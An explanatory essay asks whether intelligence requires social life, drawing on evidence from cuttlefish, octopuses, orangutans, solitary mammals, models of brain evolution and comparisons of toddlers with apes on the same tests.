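Intelligent species that live mostly alone are the most direct test of the claim that intelligence requires social life. The main candidates are octopuses, cuttlefish, orangutans, and bears. *Some solitary mammals have surprisingly social lives* (Makuya, 2024) defines a mammal species as solitary if both males and females sleep and forage alone more than half the time and meet mainly to court and mate. Octopuses are a stricter test than solitary mammals because they usually have no parent to learn from, while a solitary mammal may have spent years with its mother.

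### What cuttlefish and octopuses can do

Many cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and their relatives) live briefly and die after breeding once. The common cuttlefish lives for about two years. Parents give little or no care, so the young have to learn for themselves. Cannibalism can also make company dangerous. Basava and colleagues found records of it in 21 of the 79 species they studied, and little information either way about the rest. The last common ancestor of cephalopods and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, so cephalopods evolved their large brains independently.

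Some of the clearest evidence of cephalopod intelligence comes from a version of the "marshmallow test", in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* describes how six common cuttlefish chose between two foods in separate transparent chambers. They could eat a piece of prawn at once or leave it and wait for a live shrimp, which they preferred. The delay started at 10 seconds and rose in steps of 10. All six waited, and their longest delays ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, according to *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021). Some large-brained vertebrates, including chimpanzees, tolerate similar delays.

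Unlike the cylinder task, this test measures self-control in the strict sense. The cuttlefish that waited longest were also the quickest to learn which of two markers led to food, and to change their choice when the researchers swapped the markers. But six animals are too few to show that the two abilities are linked. Waiting may also be a fairly narrow skill in cuttlefish, which spend long periods camouflaged and motionless on the sea bed between short hunts.

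Another experiment tested memory for particular events. Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, taught 12 cuttlefish that after a first meal, prawn meat would be available again in one hour, but live shrimp only in three. Each food had its own place in the tank, and identical squares marked both places. In the test, the researchers changed the places every day, so a cuttlefish had to remember where each food had been that morning and how long ago it had eaten. The researchers put the food in the water only after the animal had chosen, so it could not choose by sight or smell.

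Half of the cuttlefish were 10 months old at the start, and half were 22 months old, near the end of their lives. Both groups reached the standard of eight correct choices in ten consecutive trials, and the older animals reached it faster. A cuttlefish choosing at random would do this well in only about 5% of sets of ten trials, so luck is a poor explanation for both groups' success. The test does not show whether a cuttlefish consciously relives the event, so Schnell and colleagues call the ability "episodic-like" memory. *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item* describes a related experiment in which all five animals could still indicate after three hours whether they had seen or smelt something new.

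Octopuses have a greater reputation for intelligence, but some of the evidence is weaker. Researchers have often tested them by repeatedly reversing which of two signs earns a reward. An animal that makes fewer mistakes with each reversal seems to have learned something general about the task. Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017) warn in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* that earlier experiments gave the octopuses extra training after each reversal, relied on strong negative reinforcement, or may have let them pick up cues from the experimenter. Field observations are still impressive. Veined octopuses carry coconut shell halves around and later fit them together as a shelter.

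Basava and colleagues describe cephalopod behaviour as comparable in complexity to that of birds and mammals. This is plausible for memory and self-control in cuttlefish, but few cephalopods have faced the same range of problems as apes or crows. The experiments show that an animal raised without parents or companions can learn flexibly, remember particular events and wait for a better reward, but not that it can match an ape.

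### Brain size in 79 cephalopod species

Basava and colleagues also tested whether social life could explain why some cephalopods have larger brains than others. They took their predictions from a mathematical model of animals that learn by themselves, and registered those predictions publicly before running the analysis. The model predicts larger brains in complex, food-rich habitats, and a weak, absent or negative relationship between brain size and social life.

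The team searched 3,933 papers for information on the 79 cephalopod species with suitable brain measurements, about 10% of all living cephalopods. Only habitat, depth and social life had complete data. For the main analysis, the team classified a species as gregarious if it usually swims in schools and as solitary otherwise. They then estimated how each trait related to brain size, adjusting for body length, shared ancestry and how much biologists had studied the species. The estimates below are in standard deviations of the logarithm of brain size.

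| Trait | Estimated effect on brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Living on or near the seafloor, compared with open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Gregarious, compared with solitary | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

Species that live on the seafloor or in shallow water tend to have larger brains, but gregarious species do not. The result for gregariousness was similar among the 54 squid and cuttlefish species alone (−0.24), so it does not depend on octopuses, none of which the team classified as gregarious. Eleven species that tolerate company without forming schools had somewhat larger brains than the others, but the interval for the difference just included zero, and these species had little else in common.

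The prediction about social life was easy to satisfy, since only a clear positive relationship would have contradicted it. Still, the interval makes a large positive effect unlikely. The study is less informative about close bonds, because a school of squid is more like a flock or herd than a troop of monkeys, and Dunbar and Shultz would not expect schooling to require a large brain.

Basava and colleagues do not claim that rich habitats caused the larger brains. A larger brain might allow a species to live in a more complicated habitat, or both might depend on some other trait. Habitat is also only a rough measure of food and complexity, and the data were too incomplete to determine the role of predators. But if octopuses are intelligent and do not live in groups, then intelligence does not require group living, even if its ecological cause remains unknown.

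### Are octopuses really solitary?

Some octopuses interact much more than biologists once thought. For *In the line of fire* (2022), Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues filmed gloomy octopuses at a crowded site in Jervis Bay, Australia. In about 21 hours of video from 2015, roughly ten animals had 1,543 interactions, including fights, mating attempts and reaches with an arm. They also threw shells, silt or algae 102 times by releasing the material in front of a jet of water, and 17 of these throws hit another octopus.

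Some of the throws may have been deliberate attacks. An octopus usually throws from between its two front arms, and 11 of 84 such throws hit another octopus. Another 14 throws were released from a different position, which changes the angle, and 6 of those hit another octopus. Vigorous throws also hit more often, but they travel farther, so they could hit more often by accident. Two females made about two-thirds of all the throws, so the pattern may partly reflect their habits.

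Other octopus species also tolerate company. *Behavior and Body Patterns of the Larger Pacific Striped Octopus* (Caldwell, Ross and colleagues, 2015) reports that mating pairs shared a den in captivity, and *I Know My Neighbour* reports that common octopuses can recognise individuals. According to *Reversal of a Spatial Discrimination Task in the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)*, there is evidence that common octopuses learn by watching one another. If so, an animal can learn from others without having evolved in a group.

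This does not make octopuses group-living animals. At Jervis Bay, food was plentiful but shelter outside the site seemed scarce, so the octopuses may have come for the dens and tolerated one another. *Social tolerance in Octopus laqueus* also cautions that crowding alone does not mean that animals are social.

Competition for mates is a more serious complication. Cephalopods breed during a short period at the end of their lives, often with many more competitors than mates. Squid and cuttlefish sometimes deceive their rivals, and Schnell and colleagues mention the suggestion that such contests helped select for complex cognition. If this is right, cephalopod intelligence may have partly social origins even though the animals live alone. That would support a broad version of the social intelligence hypothesis, in which any contest with another member of the species counts as social, but not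 the claim that intelligence requires life in a group.

### Orangutans and their mothers

Orangutans spend much more time with others than octopuses do, but less than most monkeys and apes. Humphrey had already noticed that they might be cleverer than their social life would suggest. The primatologist Carel van Schaik offers an explanation in Scientific American's *Why are Some Animals so Smart?*, based on his team's fieldwork at Suaq Balimbing, a swamp in Sumatra, Indonesia. He argues that an ape can become intelligent without a large group, but it needs others to learn from.

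The orangutans at Suaq make tools, which is rare among wild orangutans elsewhere. They push sticks into tree holes to collect honey and insects. They also use tools to get the seeds of the *Neesia* tree, which are nearly 50% fat but lie inside a tough husk filled with sharp needles. When the husk begins to split, an orangutan strips the bark from a short twig, holds the twig in its mouth and moves it up and down in the crack until the seeds come loose.

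Some of the best evidence that orangutans learn this technique from one another comes from the Alas River, which is too wide near the coast for them to cross. Orangutans and *Neesia* trees live on both sides. Van Schaik's team found tools all over the ground in a swamp on the same side as Suaq, but none in a swamp on the other side, where the orangutans tore the fruit apart instead. The presence of the tree therefore does not explain the difference. Inherited ability probably does not explain it either, because most captive orangutans can learn to use tools. However, the swamp without tools is small and supports fewer orangutans, so the orangutans there may have invented the technique and then lost it.

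Young orangutans have plenty of time to learn from their mothers, spending more than 20,000 daylight hours in close contact with them, or about four and a half years of 12-hour days. But if a mother lacks a skill, her offspring can learn it only from another orangutan. At Suaq, unusually, adults often feed close together and sometimes share food, so less skilled animals can watch experts. Across the field sites, orangutans that spend more time together also have more learned skills. Plentiful food might contribute to both, since it allows more orangutans to live near one another and may leave them more time to experiment.

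Van Schaik extends this account from learning to evolution. If a skill disappears when its inventor dies, a talent for invention benefits only that animal. But when the young learn the skill, even a small improvement in learning by observation can give them access to everything earlier generations discovered. Some mental abilities help with both observation and invention, so selection for better social learning should also produce better problem-solvers. Without that overlap, selection might favor skilled imitators that invent very little.

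### Sumatran and Bornean orangutans

If van Schaik is right, the more sociable of two closely related species should be better at solving problems, even when both grow up in similar conditions. Sumatran and Bornean orangutans separated about a million years ago, and Sumatran orangutans are more tolerant and spend more time together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of 19 Sumatran and 14 Bornean orangutans in nine European zoos. All were born in zoos and raised by their mothers.

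In the easiest task, a piece of fruit lay inside a transparent box, just behind a hole too small for the fruit to pass through. The orangutan had to stop reaching for the fruit there and find a larger opening half a metre away. All but two animals succeeded. In a harder task, the orangutan could reach honey in an L-shaped channel only with a piece of flexible rope, because a stick would not go round the corner. Only three animals worked this out, all of them Sumatran.

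The odds of solving a task were more than six times as high for a Sumatran orangutan as for a Bornean one. The standard error implies a 95% interval for this ratio from about 1.6 to 29, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. Sumatrans took longer to taste an unfamiliar food, turquoise mashed potato, and handled objects less roughly, so boldness does not explain their success. Forss and colleagues suggest that caution and self-control helped them focus on the relevant parts of each problem.

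The shared zoo conditions make an inherited difference likely, but they don't show that social life caused it. Like the comparison of crowded and scattered cichlids, this one covers only one more social population and one less social one. Sumatran forests support more orangutans than similar habitats on Borneo, which could mean that food is more plentiful there. One Bornean subspecies also has a skull capacity 14% smaller than that of Sumatran orangutans, and European zoos do not record which subspecies their animals belong to. Some of the difference in performance could therefore reflect brain size.

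Orangutans are evidence against the claim that intelligence requires group living, but only weak evidence against the broader claim that it requires social life. Bornean orangutans do not live in groups, and most of those in the experiment could solve at least one new problem. But they too depend on their mothers for years. If van Schaik's explanation is correct, orangutans are intelligent largely because of what they learn from a few companions.

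### Bears and other solitary mammals

Bears, the most successful family in the zoo experiment with the locked box, also live alone as adults. Like young orangutans, though, cubs stay with their mothers for a long time after birth.

Adult mammals that live alone may also pay close attention to their neighbours. In *Tolerant mothers*, Makuya, Pillay and colleagues (2024) studied the bush Karoo rat, a South African rodent that usually lives alone in a lodge of sticks. Over about two years of field observations, the rats interacted in only 230 of 2,062 sessions, and only 34% of those interactions were aggressive. When the team put pairs of females together in an arena, mothers almost never attacked their daughters, even after the daughters had grown up and moved away. When the team placed a caged neighbour beside a female's lodge, she reacted more aggressively to an unrelated neighbour than to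 a relative, so a solitary rat can distinguish between its neighbours.

Some supposedly solitary species form groups. *Using global remote camera data of a solitary species complex* (Twining, Sutherland and colleagues, 2024) analysed 16,483 camera-trap records of martens, wolverines and their relatives from 17 countries. The probability of seeing two or more animals together varied more than tenfold and was higher where the animals relied on patchy food such as fruit or carrion. The cameras could not show how the animals were related, so some groups may have been mothers with young. *Social organization of a solitary carnivore* (Graw, Kranstauber and Manser, 2019) found that slender mongooses, previously described as solitary, lived in groups of one to three males and up to four females that shared an area and often a den.

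These findings support the claim that high intelligence requires some dealings with others, but not the claim that it requires living in a group. The broader claim is much less interesting, because nearly every animal has to deal with mates and rivals. If such contact is enough, social life cannot explain why bears and orangutans became more intelligent than Karoo rats.

### Did solitary animals inherit their intelligence?

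A defender of the social intelligence hypothesis could reply that orangutans inherited their intelligence from ancestors that lived in groups. All the other great apes live in groups, so their common ancestor with orangutans may have done so too. Solitary living would then be a recent change that tells us little about how ape intelligence evolved. On this view, group living could still be necessary for any high intelligence to arise, even if a species can keep that intelligence after it stops living in groups.

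The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why orangutans still have large brains. Their ancestors separated from those of the African apes more than ten million years ago, and the differences between Bornean subspecies suggest that orangutan brain size can change in far less time. If group life had been the only use for a brain that needs so much energy, selection should have reduced it once the animals began to live apart. Other benefits, such as finding food or learning skills from a mother, must have been enough to maintain it. But nobody knows when the orangutan lineage became less social, so it is hard to say how long those benefits have been enough.

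Makuya and Schradin (2024) argue in *The secret social life of solitary mammals* that solitary living is an adaptation to local conditions, whereas biologists used to assume that early mammals lived alone and that groups evolved later. In *Primate social organization evolved from a flexible pair-living ancestor*, Olivier, Martin and colleagues (2024) used field records from almost 500 populations to estimate how the first primates lived about 70 million years ago. Pairs were by far the most likely arrangement, and only about 15% of individuals were solitary, according to the University of Zurich's *Early Primates Likely Lived in Pairs*. If so, even the most solitary primates alive today have a partly social ancestry.

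The evidence on primate ancestry is mixed. *Evolutionary transitions toward pair living in nonhuman primates as stepping stones* found that pair-living primates evolved most often from solitary ancestors. Conclusions about ancestry depend partly on how researchers classify the nocturnal species that once looked solitary. Olivier and colleagues also relied on fossils indicating that early primates were small and lived in trees, traits associated with pair-living today.

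Even if the first primates lived in pairs, this would not show that intelligence requires groups. A pair is not a group, and these pairs may not have been faithful or raised their young together. The first hoofed mammals may also have lived in pairs, and possibly so did the first members of the order that includes shrews and hedgehogs. Many descendants of these animals never became especially intelligent. A pair-living ancestor would at most support the weaker claim that high intelligence requires some history of lasting companionship.

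Cephalopods are much harder to explain this way. Schooling occurs only in the branch that contains squid and cuttlefish, and not in every species there, so there is little reason to think that octopuses had group-living ancestors. Anyone who claims that all high intelligence requires group living would have to show that octopuses did have such ancestors or deny that they are highly intelligent. The second option is more plausible, given the small samples and the doubts about some octopus experiments, but it makes the claim depend on where one sets the standard for high intelligence.

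### The gap between solitary animals and humans

No solitary species comes close to human intelligence. This supports only the claim that human-level intelligence requires group living. Even for that claim the evidence is weak, because no other group-living species comes close either, including chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants, which have rich social lives. Human-level intelligence has evolved in one lineage, which differs from octopuses in many ways besides its social life.

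Lifespan is one of the most important differences. A cuttlefish has about two years to learn and to use what it learns, so its short life may limit its intelligence as much as its solitude does. The two limits are connected, because an animal that learns only by trial and error has to discover everything for itself, which takes longer than learning from others, and its discoveries are lost when it dies. The argument that human-level intelligence requires social life therefore depends less on the absence of brilliant solitary animals than on whether one individual, however capable, could acquire alone what humans learn from many generations of other people.

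## Mathematical models of how large brains evolve

No experiment can test whether a solitary lineage could become as intelligent as humans, and comparing living species helps little because human intelligence evolved only once. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, argue that researchers should approach the problem as climate scientists approach the single planet they study, by building models of the process, calculating what each predicts, and keeping those that best match the evidence.

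McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, compares explaining brain evolution to understanding the design of racing cars. Correlating engine size with a car's weight and shape would reveal little about its design, because all of these features depend on one another. It would be better to calculate from the laws of physics which combination works best. Brains, bodies and diets also evolve together, which is one reason the regressions on primates gave unstable results.

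A model in which large brains evolve shows that a mechanism could have produced them, but not that it did, because different assumptions can lead to the same result. However, modelers have to state every assumption, so others can check which ones the result depends on.

### The cultural brain model

The cultural brain hypothesis holds that brains evolved to acquire, store and manage useful information, whatever its source. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, turned this idea into a simulation whose main variables are each animal's brain size, amount of adaptive knowledge, and reliance on social rather than asocial learning. Adaptive knowledge is any knowledge that helps an animal survive or breed, such as how to find water or deceive a rival.

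The model has three basic assumptions:

- Larger brains are costly, because they need more energy and take longer to develop.
- Larger brains can hold more knowledge.
- Animals with more knowledge survive better or have more offspring.

In the model, an animal's risk of dying before it can breed rises with the square of its brain size. For an animal that knows nothing, the risk is 25% with a brain of size 50 and 100% with a brain of size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk. An animal that learns by trial and error acquires, on average, a fixed share of what its own brain could hold. One that learns socially acquires a fixed share of what its teacher knows, and Muthukrishna and colleagues call this share transmission fidelity. Neither can learn more than its brain can hold.

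Each simulation began with 50 groups of 10 animals and ran for 200,000 generations. In the main runs, all the animals started as asocial learners. The researchers varied how well each kind of learning worked, how much knowledge improved survival, and how strongly breeding favored the most knowledgeable animals. They then treated the outcome of each run as a species.

### When a larger brain pays

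An example with invented numbers shows how these assumptions work together. Suppose doubling a brain's size quadruples the food it uses, so a brain of size 10 uses 4 units of food and a brain of size 20 uses 16. An animal learning alone fills 40% of its brain with knowledge, and one with a teacher learns 90% of what the teacher knows, if its brain has room. Each unit of knowledge brings in 2 units of food in a poor habitat and 4 in a rich one. The table shows the food left after subtracting what the brain uses.

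| Situation | Brain of size 10 | Brain of size 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor habitat, no teacher | 4 | 0 |
| Poor habitat, teacher who knows 20 units | 16 | 20 |
| Poor habitat, teacher who knows 10 units | 14 | 2 |
| Rich habitat, no teacher | 12 | 16 |

Without a teacher, the larger brain holds 8 units of knowledge and the smaller one holds 4. The larger brain needs 12 more units of food, so it is worth having only if each of its 4 extra units of knowledge brings in more than 3 units of food. With a teacher who knows 20 units, the larger brain holds 18 and the smaller one is full at 10. The difference is now 8 units, so the larger brain is worth having if each brings in more than 1.5 units of food. A good teacher therefore makes large brains worthwhile in habitats otherwise too poor to support them, but a rich enough habitat can support them without a teacher.

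Social learning is hard to start because someone has to discover knowledge before others can copy it. In the third row, the teacher knows only 10 units, so a pupil can learn only 9, and most of a larger brain's capacity goes unused.

### Three kinds of species

Under most settings that Muthukrishna and colleagues tried, the animals continued to rely mainly on asocial learning. Most of these species kept small brains, but some evolved large ones, especially where knowledge greatly improved survival. Basava and colleagues call this route the asocial brain hypothesis and report that it was an unexpected result of a model designed with social species in mind. They later based the predictions for their study of cephalopods on this hypothesis.

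"Asocial" refers only to how these animals learn. All of them lived in groups and competed with other members to breed. The simulation therefore shows that large brains could evolve without copying, but not that they could evolve in solitary animals. Still, the asocial learners learned nothing from their companions, so it is hard to see why they would have needed them.

In the second kind of species, animals relied mainly on social learning, and brain size was strongly correlated with group size (0.72). The correlation was weaker among mainly asocial learners (0.42), and estimates for real primates range from 0.48 to 0.61. No rule in the simulation links brain size directly to group size. Larger brains hold more knowledge, and groups that know more can support more members. Larger groups also offer more knowledge to copy, which benefits social learners most. The relationship that Dunbar found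 in primates could therefore arise even if no animal used its brain to keep track of its companions.

The simulation matches real primates less well on the length of the juvenile period. Real primates with larger brains tend to have longer juvenile periods (a correlation of 0.61), but the simulated species that relied moderately on social learning, which Muthukrishna and colleagues compare to capuchins and chimpanzees, showed no such relationship (−0.08). This may be partly a problem of measurement, because the simulation has no real juvenile period, only a second round of learning in which an animal can copy adults other than its parent.

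The third outcome is a runaway process that resembles human evolution. Social learners accumulate knowledge, which favors larger brains, which can hold still more knowledge. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an animal with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone. This happened only under a narrow set of conditions:

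- Copying had to be very accurate. Starting from asocial learners, fidelity had to be close to 100%, compared with about 85% when all the animals started as social learners.
- Trial and error had to work well enough to produce knowledge worth copying, but not so well that copying became pointless.
- Knowledge had to improve survival substantially.
- Breeding had to favor knowledgeable animals only slightly. When it favored them strongly, populations tended to get stuck as large-brained asocial learners, and many died out.

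The first threshold may be too strict, because the researchers deliberately put social learners at a disadvantage. Social learners that did not copy adults other than their parent missed the second round of learning, which asocial learners always got. Copying fidelity was also fixed in each run, although in reality better teaching or imitation could evolve. The exact figures are less convincing than the general difficulty, which is that an animal born with a larger brain than anyone else in its group cannot fill the extra space by copying. The first steps toward a large brain therefore depend partly on individual discovery.

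### An energy budget for the human brain

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, asked which challenges would produce a brain and body of human size. They modelled females who divide their energy among the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills for obtaining food. More food allows more growth, but energy spent on the brain is not available for reproduction. The model finds the growth pattern that no rare mutant could improve on.

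The females can get food through four kinds of challenge. In ecological challenges, each one works alone against nature, and in cooperative challenges, two work together against nature. In the two competitive kinds, one individual competes against another, or one pair competes against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner varied the share of each kind in steps of 10 percentage points, which took about two and a half months of computing time.

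The mix of challenges that best matched modern humans was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with no competition between individuals. It produced an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the real female average of 1.31, and a body of about the right size. The researchers had expected social challenges to matter strongly, according to The Scientist's *What made human brains so big*.

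In the best-fitting version of the model, ecological challenges made brains larger and cooperation made them smaller, so these percentages do not mean that cooperation caused 30% of the growth of the human brain. Cooperation improved the match because ecological challenges alone produced brains of about Neanderthal size, which are larger than ours. The exact split is also uncertain, because González-Forero and Gardner found that moderate changes to the ecological and cooperative shares made little difference to the match, whereas small changes to the competitive shares made it much worse.

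### Why competition and cooperation did not enlarge the brain

The formula for success explains why competition failed. The share of the time that an individual succeeds at a challenge is

S = c / (c + d),

where c is her competence, which increases with skill, and d is the difficulty of the challenge. In an ecological challenge, the difficulty is constant. If it is 1, raising competence from 1 to 9 raises the success rate from 50% to 90%.

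In a contest between individuals, the difficulty each female faces is her rival's competence. A female who is more skilled than her rivals wins more often, so selection can favor greater skill, as Humphrey's ratchet requires. But her advantage disappears as the skill spreads. Once everyone has a competence of 9, the success rate is 9 / (9 + 9), or 50% again. Everyone's brain now uses more energy, but no one gets more food to run it.

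The outcome depended on how quickly the returns from learning diminished. If each new skill added much less than the last, competition between individuals made brains smaller. If the returns fell more slowly, competition produced larger brains but bodies smaller than those of real humans. In some versions, even moderate competition made growing a brain or body pointless, and the females put their energy into early reproduction instead.

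Cooperation reduced brain size because partners could rely on each other's skill. In the version of the model that fitted humans best, a pair's skill is the geometric mean of the two partners' skills, √(x × y). If one partner alone doubles her skill, the pair's skill rises by only 41%, and her partner shares that benefit without having to grow or maintain a larger brain.

### Objections to the energy model

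The most serious objection to González-Forero and Gardner's model is that its setup favored the ecological explanation. Good measurements exist for some quantities in the model, such as the energy the brain uses, but not for others, such as the energy needed to learn a skill. They chose values for nine of the poorly measured quantities, within plausible ranges, so that the model matched human growth when all challenges were ecological, and then kept those values fixed while adding social challenges. A fairer test would adjust the uncertain values separately for each mixture of challenges and compare the best version of each.

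The model also leaves out much of what the social intelligence hypothesis is about. Skill only helps a female get food, so she cannot use it to win allies, gain rank or protect her offspring from rivals. Her risk of death is constant, and there are no males. At most four individuals take part in any challenge, and none has to remember past encounters or keep track of relationships. The result is evidence against the idea that competition for food produced the human brain, but we can conclude little from it about Dunbar's version or about competition for mates.

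The model also omits culture, which may be essential to the result. Human-sized brains evolved in the model only when the returns from learning diminished slowly. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have this effect, because someone surrounded by knowledgeable people always has something useful left to learn. McElreath accepts that the results are consistent with this explanation but calls the connection speculative. He also notes that there are few measurements of how skills grow with age, and that a model built to explain human brains has no clear implications for other species. Even within the human family, the model's match was more than ten times worse for three small-brained species, including *Australopithecus afarensis*.

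In a later version of the model, published in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), the brain grew as a by-product of selection for fertility. A challenging ecology and what looked like cumulative culture caused genes for larger brains also to increase the number of mature ovarian follicles. But this result follows largely from the model's assumptions. The chance of survival was constant and fertility depended directly only on the follicles, so selection could not favor brain size itself. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge this, and also that the model gets some of the timing wrong, since the simulated Neanderthals reached their final brain size much earlier than the fossils indicate.

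### Networks that play cooperation games

Social problems had a much larger effect in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012), which simulated populations of 50 individuals, each with a small artificial neural network as its brain. Mutations could add or remove neurons, up to a maximum of 20, and each neuron slightly reduced the individual's fitness. The individuals played repeated games against one another, using their networks to decide whether to cooperate based on the results of earlier rounds.

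One game was the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators received 6 points each and two defectors received 2 each. When only one player defected, the defector received 7 and the cooperator 1. Defecting therefore always scores more in a single round, even though both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The other game was the snowdrift game, in which a player facing a defector does better by cooperating than by defecting, so some cooperation survives even if the players meet only once.

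Over 50,000 generations, the networks evolved strategies resembling well-known ones such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Many based their moves on several earlier rounds. Some forgave a single defection, and others cooperated at first and then began to cheat. Selection for more neurons was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single encounter, because a player then gained most from telling cooperators and cheats apart.

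Complex strategies could also favor further complexity. In the snowdrift game, selection for additional neurons increased as strategies like tit-for-tat became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were cooperative, since a conditional cooperator gains little if almost everyone defects. The process was cyclical, however. Once cooperation was common, simple networks that always cooperated could do well with a smaller fitness penalty. Their success allowed defectors to spread, and the cycle began again.

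The simulation supports Humphrey's central idea that dealing with others can select for intelligence, but it could not show whether social problems matter more than ecological ones, because the networks only played games and never had to find food or make tools. A network of twenty artificial neurons is also far simpler than an ape's brain. As McNally and colleagues point out, the number of neurons measures the potential for complex behaviour rather than how sensible the behaviour is.

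### Why the models disagree

The models reach different conclusions largely because other animals play a different part in each.

| Model | Role of other animals | Benefit of a better brain | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muthukrishna and colleagues | Sources of knowledge and rivals for breeding | Survival and offspring | Large brains can evolve through asocial or social learning |
| González-Forero and Gardner | Partners and competitors in getting food | Energy | Ecological challenges enlarge the brain, and cooperation usually shrinks it |
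| McNally and colleagues | Partners who may cheat | Points in repeated games | Conditional cooperation can favor more complex networks |

The clearest disagreement is over cooperation, which reduced brain size in the energy model but favored additional neurons in the games. Partners in the energy model always contribute whatever skill they have, so nobody needs to judge them, whereas players in the games can be cheated and have to decide whom to trust. Both results could be correct if animals can manage with smaller brains when their partners are reliable but need larger ones when they are not. This would fit Kverková and colleagues' explanation for mole-rats, whose helpers have little to gain from outwitting their relatives. McNally and colleagues similarly suggest that close kinship may hold back intelligence by making unconditional cooperation worthwhile.

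The effect of competition on brain size depends on what individuals compete for. Competing for food did not produce human brains because it gave the population no extra energy to run them. In a simulation by Gavrilets and Vose, which Muthukrishna and colleagues describe, males evolved larger brains because the strategies they learned won them mates. Competition for mates can favor the winners without increasing the food supply, although the population still needs enough food to support the larger brains.

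The cultural brain model is compatible with either kind of benefit because it does not specify what the knowledge is about. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* makes the same point about the broader idea that culture drives brain growth. The skill could be toolmaking or social manipulation, as long as it is difficult, useful and learned accurately from others. A runaway process could therefore start with social competition and continue with technology, or the reverse.

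To decide between these possibilities, researchers need to compare many models with the same fossils and growth records. This has recently become practical for the energy model, because a run that used to take three or four days now takes three or four minutes. So far, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles have compared only one model with the evidence, and only informally.

The energy model also comes closest to describing a highly intelligent solitary animal. When the model includes only ecological challenges, females obtain all their food alone once their mothers stop providing for them. They still evolve brains as large as those of late *Homo erectus* if the returns from learning diminish quickly, and as large as those of Neanderthals if they diminish slowly. This is weak evidence that such an animal is possible, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit humans, whose ancestors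 were social. The model also does not explain how learning could remain so rewarding for an animal with nobody to learn from. The cultural brain model does not explain this either, because its asocial learners cannot build on their own discoveries. If they get a second chance to learn, they start again from nothing and keep the better result.

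## Social learning and the human case

The case for a social origin of intelligence is strongest for humans, because much of what people can do depends on knowledge from others. But many species live in groups without building ships or farming, so group living alone can't explain human intelligence. Some researchers argue that humans became unusually good at learning from one another, and others argue that rivalry between human groups drove the growth of the brain.

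### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Applied to humans, the cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that young children develop special skills for communicating with people and learning from them, but are otherwise not much cleverer than apes. On this view, abilities such as mathematics come later, from what those skills let children learn. If so, there should be an age, before children learn to write or start school, when they do no better than apes on problems about objects but much better on problems about people. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should do better on both.

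In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. Physical tasks included following a reward as its hiding place moved and choosing a tool that would work. Social tasks included copying a solution, following a person's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

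| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The results fit the cultural hypothesis well, but the averages make the pattern look neater than it is. Social learning makes up a third of the social score but consisted of only three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social score falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The physical scores are also less equal than they seem. In a single trial that required using a stick to reach a reward, 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. On the other three causality tasks, the children scored about 80% and the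 chimpanzees 63%.

Children and apes still differ sharply in how they copy. Scientific American's *No Monkeying Around* describes a task in which food was inside a tube. The children quickly got it out by copying the experimenter, while the apes mostly bit, scratched and pummeled the tube.

### Were the tests fair to the apes?

Humans designed and ran the tests, so the children were learning from their own species and the apes were not, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species. The apes were also bolder than the children with new people and objects, and boldness did not predict social scores. Nervousness is therefore unlikely to explain the apes' lower social scores, but they may still be less inclined to copy a human than another ape.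 Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Since people have bred dogs to live with them, the social score may partly measure how closely an animal attends to humans.

Upbringing could have affected the results in either direction. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, which should have made people easier for them to read. But *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* (2011) describes orphans at Tchimpounga, one of the two sanctuaries where the chimpanzees lived, and losing a mother may harm social development in particular. The chimpanzees did well on the physical tasks, so a general impairment is less likely. They were also 10 years old on average, so equal physical scores do not mean that the two species have equal potential.

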